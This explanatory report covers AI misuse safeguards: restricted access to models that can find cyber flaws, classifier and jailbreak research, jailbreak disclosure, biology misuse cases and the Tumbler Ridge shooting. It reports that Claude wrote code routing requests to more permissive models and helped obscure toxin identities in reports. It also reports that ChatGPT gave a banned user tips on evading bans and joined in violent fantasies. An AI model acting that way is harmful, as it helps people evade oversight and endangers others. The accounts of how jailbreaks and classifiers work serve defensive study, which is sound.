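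Garrity's observation that attackers have exploited almost none of the flaws is harder to interpret. A flaw may go unexploited because a maintainer fixed it before any attacker learned of it, in which case the work succeeded, or because no attacker would have bothered with it anyway. Researchers could distinguish these cases by checking whether attackers later go after similar flaws in programs that Glasswing did not scan.

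### Other restrictions on powerful models

OpenAI has a comparable programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Meserole told Congress that this programme and Glasswing help trusted security practitioners find and fix flaws faster, and that they give people who protect critical infrastructure access to advanced capabilities. Anthropic's verification programme lifts certain cyber safeguards for the professionals it approves.

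A developer that withholds a model from the public only has to control who gets access. If it releases the model and lifts the safeguards for selected users, it can help many more defenders, but the safeguards then have to hold against everyone else. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardened test network when its safeguards were switched off. An attacker who bypassed the safeguards, or who passed as a legitimate defender, might be able to use the model to break into a real company's network.

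Governments can restrict access too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. One of the models was evidently Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched that month, since a research note cited in the paper calls the episode "The Fable Precedent".

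Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as "ostensibly" about cyber risk and report that the trigger was the models' ability to find serious flaws in widely used software. They mention no attack in which anyone had used the models. If cyber misuse was the real reason, the order was an attempt to prevent attacks before they happened. It also took a defensive tool away from businesses and government users in allied countries without warning.

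The suspension was evidently temporary, because by September Fable was generally available again.

### How long the head start lasts

All of these restrictions are meant to give defenders time to use a capability before attackers have an equivalent. That head start ends when someone releases a comparable open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

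These averages hide large differences between tasks. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of them, while the most capable closed models did on about 20. It did better against a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, completing the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

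Defenders may therefore still have a useful head start on sophisticated browser exploits, but very little on attacks against poorly defended office networks. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap in what attackers can use, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The head start can also end early if an attacker uses a stolen API key or a working jailbreak instead of waiting for an open-weight model, or if a competing developer releases an equally capable closed model with weaker safeguards. But organisations that receive a model months before its public release may have a head start longer than the usual lag.

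A simple calculation shows how much protection a given head start can provide. Suppose a fix is ready on the first day and the number of unpatched systems halves every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still unpatched is

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

As an illustration, if the number of exposed systems halves every two months, 25% remain exposed after four months and about 9% after seven.

| Time for unpatched systems to halve | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
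|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 4 months | 50% | 30% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

The exposed share depends only on the ratio of the head start *t* to the halving time *h*, so installing patches twice as fast does as much good as doubling the head start. This is encouraging because software makers and their customers can speed up patching but have little influence over when someone releases a strong open-weight model. Extra months also do little for organisations that patch very slowly. If the exposed share takes a year to halve, three more months reduce it only from 79% to 67%.

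Patching can be much faster than anything in the table. In December 2025, researchers disclosed a maximum-severity flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) cites scans that found 77,664 vulnerable internet addresses on 5 December and 28,964 two days later. That is a halving time of about 34 hours, although some owners may have taken their systems offline instead of patching them. Even so, attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within hours of its disclosure. The flaw also received enormous publicity, which most flaws do not.

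The model is optimistic because it assumes that a fix is ready immediately. If maintainers need three months to produce one, a four-month head start leaves only one month to install it. If the share of exposed systems halves every two months, 71% would still be exposed at the end of that month. For the thousands of Glasswing flaws that still have no fix, all affected systems remain exposed.

A head start for defenders protects only the systems that eventually get the fix. In October 2026, a cyberattack disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Danfoss, which made the systems, said most of those that failed were older models that no longer received patches. If 10% of systems never get a fix and the number of other unpatched systems halves every two months, about 33% of all systems remain exposed after four months and 18% after seven, and the share never drops below 10%, however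 long the head start.

This problem is worse for software that is included in other products. SQLite fixed its flaw in June 2025, but each company that had built SQLite into its own product then needed to issue an update too. By October 2026, the flaw's official entry also listed older versions of two Siemens industrial products as affected.

### How a fix helps attackers

Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the old and new versions of the program, and the changed lines usually point to the flaw. They can then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Skilled people have done this for years, but it is slow work.

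The exploit_agent framework that Google reported in November 2026 automated this work and ran around the clock against popular website software. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that n-days suit AI better than zero-days because a model may have to search an entire program to find a zero-day, but can focus on the changed code and the maker's notes to find an n-day.

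Google's figures are consistent with this. Between January and August 2026, the number of newly disclosed flaws and exploits nearly doubled. The number of zero-days that attackers exploited rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although there were 22 in August. Defenders' searches probably account for some of the increase in disclosures, so the figures don't measure how much attackers have gained.

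Two cases show how quickly flaws can be exploited. By late August, hackers were using a pair of flaws in office print-management software. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had built working attacks with AI. Four days after the disclosure, a security company saw one attacker hitting hundreds of organisations, probably with AI's help. In October, a video of an attack on PHP, a common programming language for websites, and an early copy of the corrected code both appeared before the official fix. Attackers could therefore study the repair before most users could install it.

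In the PHP case, AI also produced hundreds of supposed exploits that appeared online after the fix. None worked, but security teams still had to test them in case one did.

When a maintainer publishes a fix, defenders' head start on that flaw may shrink from months to days, because attackers no longer need a model that could have found the flaw unaided. A defender who publishes 1,000 fixes also points attackers to 1,000 flaws, so the benefit depends on how quickly people install the updates.

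Holding back a fix isn't much safer, because an attacker could find the flaw independently. The team behind OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers, reported that outside researchers had independently rediscovered several flaws found by AI tools. The team therefore plans to release fixes more often instead of collecting them into larger updates, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly security updates. Canonical now offers some Ubuntu customers patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them.

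The volume of software fixes is already hard to manage. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November 2026 update, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Administrators also have good reason to test updates before installing them. In April, a Microsoft update caused some Windows servers to restart repeatedly, and the company had to issue an emergency fix.

Organisations that can't install every security update at once need to choose which to install first. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only around 200 had appeared on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. Starting with that list is sensible, but it can't protect the first victims because a flaw is added only after someone has exploited it. India's cybersecurity agency advises fixing exploited flaws on internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible". For phones,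 laptops and small offices, automatic updates are probably the only realistic way to approach that speed.

### Using the time to build defences

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner makes the best-known argument for treating restrictions as a way to gain time. She calls the time before widely available models catch up with the most advanced ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it.

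Toner's argument rests on falling training costs. The best model at a given time may be extremely expensive to train, but a few years later someone can match it for much less. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that wanted to stop people from getting a particular hacking ability would therefore have to monitor more and more of them, eventually including anyone with a good home computer. Toner thinks this would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom.

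She still supports limited delays, such as keeping a new model private for a while. Better forecasting would also lengthen the buffer, because preparation could start before the model exists. Some evidence suggests such forecasts are possible. Meserole told Congress that researchers in early 2025 had predicted a score of 87% on a difficult programming test by early 2026. The leading models at the start of the year scored around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%.

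Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use the time. They set aside measures that change the model or limit access to it, and group the rest by where they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

The hospital from earlier sections could use all three against the phishing group. It could remove staff email addresses from its website to make the group's preparation harder. It could limit the number of employees who can open the payroll system, so that most stolen passwords would be useless there. It could also keep a tested backup of its records, so that doctors could continue treating patients after a successful attack. These measures don't require access to Mythos, and they would also help against a human attacker.

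This broader approach also makes up for some of the weaknesses of patching. If an old scanner no longer receives updates, a hospital can disconnect it from the internet. A good backup is useful whatever the attacker exploited, including flaws that nobody had found in time to patch.

### Who gets protected

The organisations with early access are mostly the ones that need the least help. Meserole warned that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are particularly exposed. Attackers might once have ignored them as not worth the effort, but automation makes them easier to attack. A rural water company is unlikely to be among the first that Anthropic invites, and might not have anyone to act on the results if it were.

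Supporters of restricted access can reply that the water company benefits indirectly, because if Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who runs Windows can install the update. This is a good reason to begin with the makers of widely used software, and probably the strongest justification for Glasswing's original choice of partners. But these updates don't protect specialised equipment that no partner makes, and they help only those who install them. Paying technicians to update small utilities' systems might help those utilities more than giving them access to a better model.

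The objection that patching is slower than discovery is harder to answer. If maintainers can fix only a small share of the flaws a model finds, finding more adds little protection and may increase the danger. Anthropic and its partners could concentrate on the flaws that attackers are most likely to find and exploit, and supply a tested fix with each report. More money for maintainers would also help. Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent enormous damage. She still thinks effort is better spent preparing than trying to contain the capability indefinitely.

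The current lag of four to seven months makes this concern more pressing. That is enough time for Mozilla to fix its browser, but hardly enough for a local government to find the money for new equipment.

Another problem is that Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, which gave its partners better security and a potential commercial advantage over competitors that had to wait. Outsiders can check some of the results, as Garrity did with the published ledger, but they can't tell from it which applicants the company turned away. Anthropic could reduce this concern by publishing its selection criteria or letting an independent body choose some of the participants.

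Giving the decision to a government would not necessarily be fairer. The June order left allied countries without access or any contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that any state without its own leading AI developer should plan for this to happen again, and they recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. A strong open-weight model can therefore end favoured defenders' head start and give excluded defenders their first dependable tool. Kimi K3 is weaker than the best American models, but no company or government can switch off a copy that an ally runs on its own computers.

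## Biological research requests and the repair of broken safeguards

Software makers can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine usually takes years. A head start therefore helps defenders less when the threat is a virus that someone could make more dangerous with a model's help, so developers rely more on stopping the model from giving that help. This is difficult because many of the people who ask for it are working scientists, and the same experiment can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon.

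In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published evidence like this before.

### The chikungunya grant application

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger biological property. Mosquitoes spread the virus, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The proposed work concerned how easily the virus spreads and how it evades the immune system.

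Knowing which changes make a virus more harmful can help scientists design better vaccines and treatments, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Chikungunya has no licensed treatment, and because it circulates naturally, health authorities would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak.

The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This worried Anthropic enough that it investigated further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

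Investigators linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised its users' location and used a service that kept no record of their conversations. It could also send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

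Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified government authorities and the other affected AI developers. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and it changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research, and Anthropic inferred from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

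The classifier therefore blocked the researchers from getting help with one document, and the bans delayed the operator by a few days. The warning to government authorities may be more useful, since they can watch a laboratory or raise the matter with the country concerned.

### Four harder cases

Another researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these models gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. The safeguards limited the help but didn't end it, and the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with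 Claude.

In the third case, a reseller's customer used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune response. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same findings could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable that response.

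The last two researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, largely for medical aims such as new painkillers. The classifiers let most of this through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons. One researcher had Claude keep the identity of the toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. It might have found a ban harder to justify if the researchers had worked in a supported one.

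Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and some may not know what their work is for. Thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme contributed to biological weapons, but most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a model that judged sincerity perfectly would have helped many of them.

Outsiders cannot easily check these accounts because Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries. The precaution is reasonable, since a mistaken accusation could endanger a scientist. Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions helps put the cases in proportion. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

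### Why newer models restrict more research

In tests, Anthropic's 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, fell well below the level at which they could meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biology. The company therefore aimed its safeguards mainly at novices who wanted to recreate known weapons. It says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, so it launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological research that could be used for either beneficial or harmful purposes.

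This change affects legitimate scientists much more than the earlier safeguards did, because biologists routinely request help with designing studies and interpreting results, the same help a malicious expert would need. Few of them ever request the instructions a novice would need to make a known weapon.

Some independent evidence suggests that even earlier models helped novices. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology procedure. Those using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those using only the internet. For example, if 10% of the internet group had written feasible plans, about 34% of the AI group would have done so. But a feasible plan is much easier to produce than a successful experiment, which also takes equipment, materials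 and practical skill.

### Layers of defence

Developers usually combine several safeguards. Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a jailbreak can still extract it, but the user then has to get past classifiers on both the request and the answer. Reviewing flagged accounts can turn up evidence unavailable to classifiers, such as the platform behind the chikungunya application.

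Verified access for scientists resembles the programmes for security professionals. The developer confirms who a scientist is and where they work, then gives them capabilities it withholds from the public. This lets the developer apply stricter classifiers to everyone else without cutting off all legitimate research.

### What classifiers catch and what they cost

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trains them. Researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics, and a language model generates harmless and harmful examples from it. The researchers add translations, rewordings and known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the whole set. When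 a new threat appears, they can amend the list and generate new examples.

In automated tests on chemical weapons questions, a Claude model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The paper's best-known result came from an earlier prototype, which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused far more requests than the later version, so this test doesn't show that the later version was equally strong.

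*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. Testers tried to get answers to eight harmful questions. The researchers counted a serious flaw when a single attack worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computation, relative to the first design | Serious flaws found | Testers' attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
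|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, stronger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design is cheaper because the probe costs almost nothing to run and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive because it only passes requests on and doesn't refuse them itself. If the first design still added about 24% to the cost of running Claude, the last would add less than 1%.

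By Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements, the new system refuses about a third fewer requests than the first design (0.05% compared with 0.073%). They contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper instead, which makes the improvement look larger.

The large fall in cost is the firmest result for the third design, and it matters because a developer can afford to run a cheap safeguard on every conversation. The evidence that the design is also harder to break is weaker. If it failed at the same rate as the first design, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce three or four serious flaws, but a simple statistical model still gives about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different questions and rewards, and experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

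### Repairing a safeguard after a jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rapid Response* that developers should get better at repairing imperfect defences instead of expecting to build a perfect one. Their method is the basis for a repair cycle with four main steps.

1. A user, a tester or the developer's own monitoring reports a jailbreak.
2. The developer reproduces it to confirm that it works and that the answers are harmful.
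3. A language model writes many variants of the jailbreak, and the developer trains a classifier on them together with harmless requests.
4. The developer checks that the new classifier doesn't refuse too many harmless requests, then puts it into service.

The variants are important because a classifier trained on a single example might block only that example. Peng and colleagues tested the method on three models and six types of jailbreak. Their best classifier, trained on about 1,000 variants of one example of each type, cut the success rate of the same jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions it had not been trained on by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Generating more variants helped much more than using a stronger model to write them.

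A 15-fold reduction in a jailbreak's success rate may not stop someone who keeps trying. Suppose an altered jailbreak used to work 60% of the time and now works 4% of the time. If each attempt is independent, an attacker with 50 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, but an attacker who loses the account after five attempts has only an 18% chance. The repaired classifier is therefore much more useful if the developer also reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger it.

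Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer would discover a successful jailbreak soon after it happened. That is less likely when a customer's conversations leave no records, as on the platform in the chikungunya case.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that retraining is sometimes not enough. Testers found two general weaknesses in the first design that Cunningham and colleagues examined, and the researchers responded by changing the classifier's input. The new design had about half as many serious flaws per attempt, but it increased computation by 50% until further changes reduced the overhead. Redesigning a classifier in this way takes much longer than training it on new examples.

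### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first system, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI attributed progress of this kind to extra safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to companies' work on finding and fixing jailbreaks.

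Seven hours is still less than a working day for an expert. A novice would probably need far longer, unless someone shared a working jailbreak. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and US government auditors have also bypassed safeguards in covert tests.

The strength of safeguards also varies between types of request and between models. Xander Davies of AISI described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful categories (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). Among models in a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work its developer puts into them.

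These measurements cover models released up to October 2025. The automated attack that AISI announced in February 2026 may have reduced the expert time needed since then, though developers have also improved their defences.

### Reporting jailbreaks safely

The repair cycle can't begin until the developer learns of the jailbreak, and outside researchers often have no good way to report one. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

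*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) described how leading developers handled jailbreak reports as of August. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons, but only from selected researchers who signed non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks that the company had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

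In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google has argued that formal disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues support the view that fixes can be quick, though Anthropic's redesign shows that some take the kind of work Google describes.

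Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave link this to the US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, which they say followed an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic then opened an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish it once they agree the timing with Anthropic. The company also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It had no equally open programme for biology, where a jailbreak could do at least as much harm.

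Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept reports year-round and publish the rules it uses to grade them. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and publish how long repairs took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

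Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have supported a similar approach. In September 2025 they suggested principles for programmes that accept or reward reports of bypassed safeguards, according to Professional Security. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* that they thought the OpenAI and Anthropic bounty programmes could be useful.

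The main argument for secrecy is that a published jailbreak can help attackers before the developer has fixed it. A fix is also less final than a software patch, since altered versions of the jailbreak may still work, and nobody can recall a flawed open-weight model. These risks justify keeping the prompts and harmful answers confidential, perhaps permanently, but not forbidding a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Because developers advertise how well their models resist attack, and a written record could help someone sue them, they also have an interest in playing down reports.

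Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have an interest in the dispute, because researchers like them would benefit from more open and better-paid programmes. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Publishing repair times would help settle the dispute, because outsiders can't currently tell how quickly developers act on reports.

### Access for legitimate biologists

The low refusal rates in Anthropic's papers are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses. Suppose one request in 200 concerns sensitive biology, and the model refuses only requests of that kind. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that it refuses 10% of them. Some of those refusals would be correct, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. The Frontier Model Forum also warns, in its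 brief on biological safeguards, that filters can block many legitimate scientific questions. Developers could show how serious the problem is by publishing refusal rates for biologists alone.

Some people also question whether companies should set these restrictions. In an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said developers were making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. A biologist who thinks a restriction is unreasonable can complain to the company but cannot appeal to anything like a public ethics board.

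Anthropic concluded from the five cases that a classifier can't reliably tell good intentions from bad in advanced biology. It believes the strongest capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users, with checks on accounts and institutions and enough stored data to identify misuse. These programmes would help a vaccine researcher whose work looks alarming out of context. The Forum points out drawbacks including delays, loss of privacy, the use of stolen identities and the exclusion of people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

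Checking credentials also doesn't establish what the research is for. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and a scientist in a state weapons programme might have a spotless employment record. Verification does make the researcher accountable, and gives the developer a name and an institution if the work later raises concerns. It can't help harmless scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and some of them will presumably keep using resellers.

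People who are refused access can also turn to open-weight models, where the developer can't check anyone's identity. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the data before training. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and was selective in what it removed, but that further training might undo it. Companies that make DNA to order can intervene later by checking both the customer and the requested sequence. These checks work whichever model the customer used, but not every company makes them.

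## Signs of planned violence: Tumbler Ridge and the GAO's covert tests

Companies that make DNA can stop a dangerous experiment by refusing an order, because the scientist needs what they sell. But someone planning to attack people nearby usually doesn't need an AI model, so closing their account does little to protect anyone. The developer may help most by referring the case to police. In 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over violent content but decided not to refer the case. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a rural community in British Columbia.

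### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

OpenAI found the account in June 2025 through automated tools and human investigation. The user had described violent scenarios in conversations, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw a sign of real-world violence and urged managers to warn the authorities, but the managers declined, according to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, which draws on reporting by the BBC and the Wall Street Journal.

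OpenAI closed the account that month. It later said it had considered a referral, but that the activity did not appear to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

The attack came on 10 February 2026, more than seven months after the ban. The attacker killed eight people at a home and a secondary school, then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) with information about the account, and the RCMP confirmed this. The public learned of the ban about ten days after the shooting, when the Wall Street Journal reported it.

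### What became clear later

The attacker had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI discovered it only after the RCMP announced the attacker's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president for global policy, acknowledged this in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that the attacker had somehow got past the systems meant to stop banned users from opening new accounts.

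In September, the American magazine Mother Jones published an investigation based on some of the attacker's conversations. ChatGPT had reportedly given tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot: "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." In late November, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had also given advice about weapons accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack, according to Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

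Other companies and websites had evidence too. The online gaming company Roblox had banned the attacker's account over a game that simulated a shooting spree. The attacker had also posted about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters, and reporters attributed disturbing comments on a gore website to the attacker.

| Evidence | Could OpenAI's reviewers have used it in June 2025? | When it became public |
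|---|---|---|
| Violent conversations on the first account | Yes | February 2026 |
| Roblox ban and posts on other websites | Only by looking beyond ChatGPT, and some may be from later | February 2026 |
| Second ChatGPT account | No, OpenAI found it after the shooting | After the shooting |
| Reported advice on avoiding another ban | Apparently not, since a first ban had already happened | September 2026 |
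| Alleged advice about weapons accessories | Unclear | November 2026 |

The June 2025 decision is hard to judge fairly because anyone who reads those conversations now knows what happened next. OpenAI's staff didn't know, and they disagreed. A referral might have led police to visit and find nothing that justified further action, or it might have started a process that prevented the attack.

OpenAI's failure is clearer with the second account. If the press reports are right, a banned user returned and discussed how to avoid being banned again, and OpenAI's monitoring did not connect the two accounts. That conversation would have been a strong warning sign whatever the rules on referral. OpenAI had not answered questions from the journalist who obtained the conversations when he was interviewed in September for *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*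 (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

O'Leary promised in the letter that OpenAI would get better at detecting people who evade bans, giving priority to "the highest risk offenders". The company would also strengthen its protocols for contacting police and set up a direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement.

OpenAI faces multiple lawsuits over the shooting, and British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating and has ordered the company to produce documents. Some of this scrutiny may take years. In October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the commissioner's order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The lawsuits and the investigation could establish what OpenAI's staff saw in June 2025 and why managers overruled some of them. Outsiders now know about this mainly through leaks and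 the company's own statements.

### What "credible" and "imminent" require

OpenAI's threshold mainly requires that a risk be credible and imminent. In ordinary usage, a risk is credible if there is good reason to think the person intends the harm and could carry it out. A named target, access to a weapon or steps already taken would all count as evidence. A risk is imminent if the harm is likely to happen soon. The hypothetical conversations below show how the two conditions work together.

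| Conversation | Credible? | Imminent? | Meets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user drafts a violent scene for a crime novel | No | No | No |
| A user rages about a former manager, then says he would never hurt anyone | Weakly | No | No |
| Over several weeks, a user keeps returning to the idea of attacking a former workplace and mentions owning a gun | Probably | No | No |
| The same user writes that it will happen on Friday | Yes | Yes | Yes |

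The third conversation is the difficult one. The user may be dangerous but has given no date, so a developer that applies the rule strictly would not call the police. If it bans the user instead, it will probably never see the message about Friday. A test of imminence works best while someone is still monitoring the user, and a ban ends that monitoring unless the developer can recognise the user if they return, which OpenAI could not do in the Tumbler Ridge case.

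One remedy is to lower the threshold for referral when a user is banned. If reviewers think a user is dangerous enough to remove, and the danger is credible, they could make a referral before they lose the ability to see what that person is doing. Another is to use emergency calls for imminent threats and slower reports to a specialist team for credible threats without a date. The slower reports would give police time to check what they already know about the person before visiting.

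O'Leary's letter described contacting police "when conversations cross the line into an imminent and credible risk". The risk must still be both imminent and credible, so the effect of the new protocols depends on how readily reviewers decide that a conversation meets both conditions.

AI companies have no common threshold for going to the authorities, and they have done so over quite different levels of risk. Anthropic notified governments about the chikungunya project even though nobody seemed about to release a virus, so a strict test of imminence would have ruled that referral out. Reporting a smaller chance of harm makes some sense for a biological weapon, which could kill far more people than one gunman. But the referral also shows that developers choose whether to require imminence, and can drop that condition when they think the stakes are high enough.

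The choice of reviewer also matters. In June 2025 investigators read the conversations, a larger group debated them, and managers made the final decision. Managers can weigh consequences that an investigator may overlook, but they also answer for the company's reputation and customer relations. A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the decision to a small team trained in threat assessment and recording the reasons whenever someone overrules it.

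### Why most flags are wrong

Planned violence is rare, so false alarms would far outnumber real cases, as they did with the phishing groups. Suppose 1,200 of a service's 1.2 billion users, or one in a million, are planning violence. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 1,188 planners and about 1.2 million innocent people.

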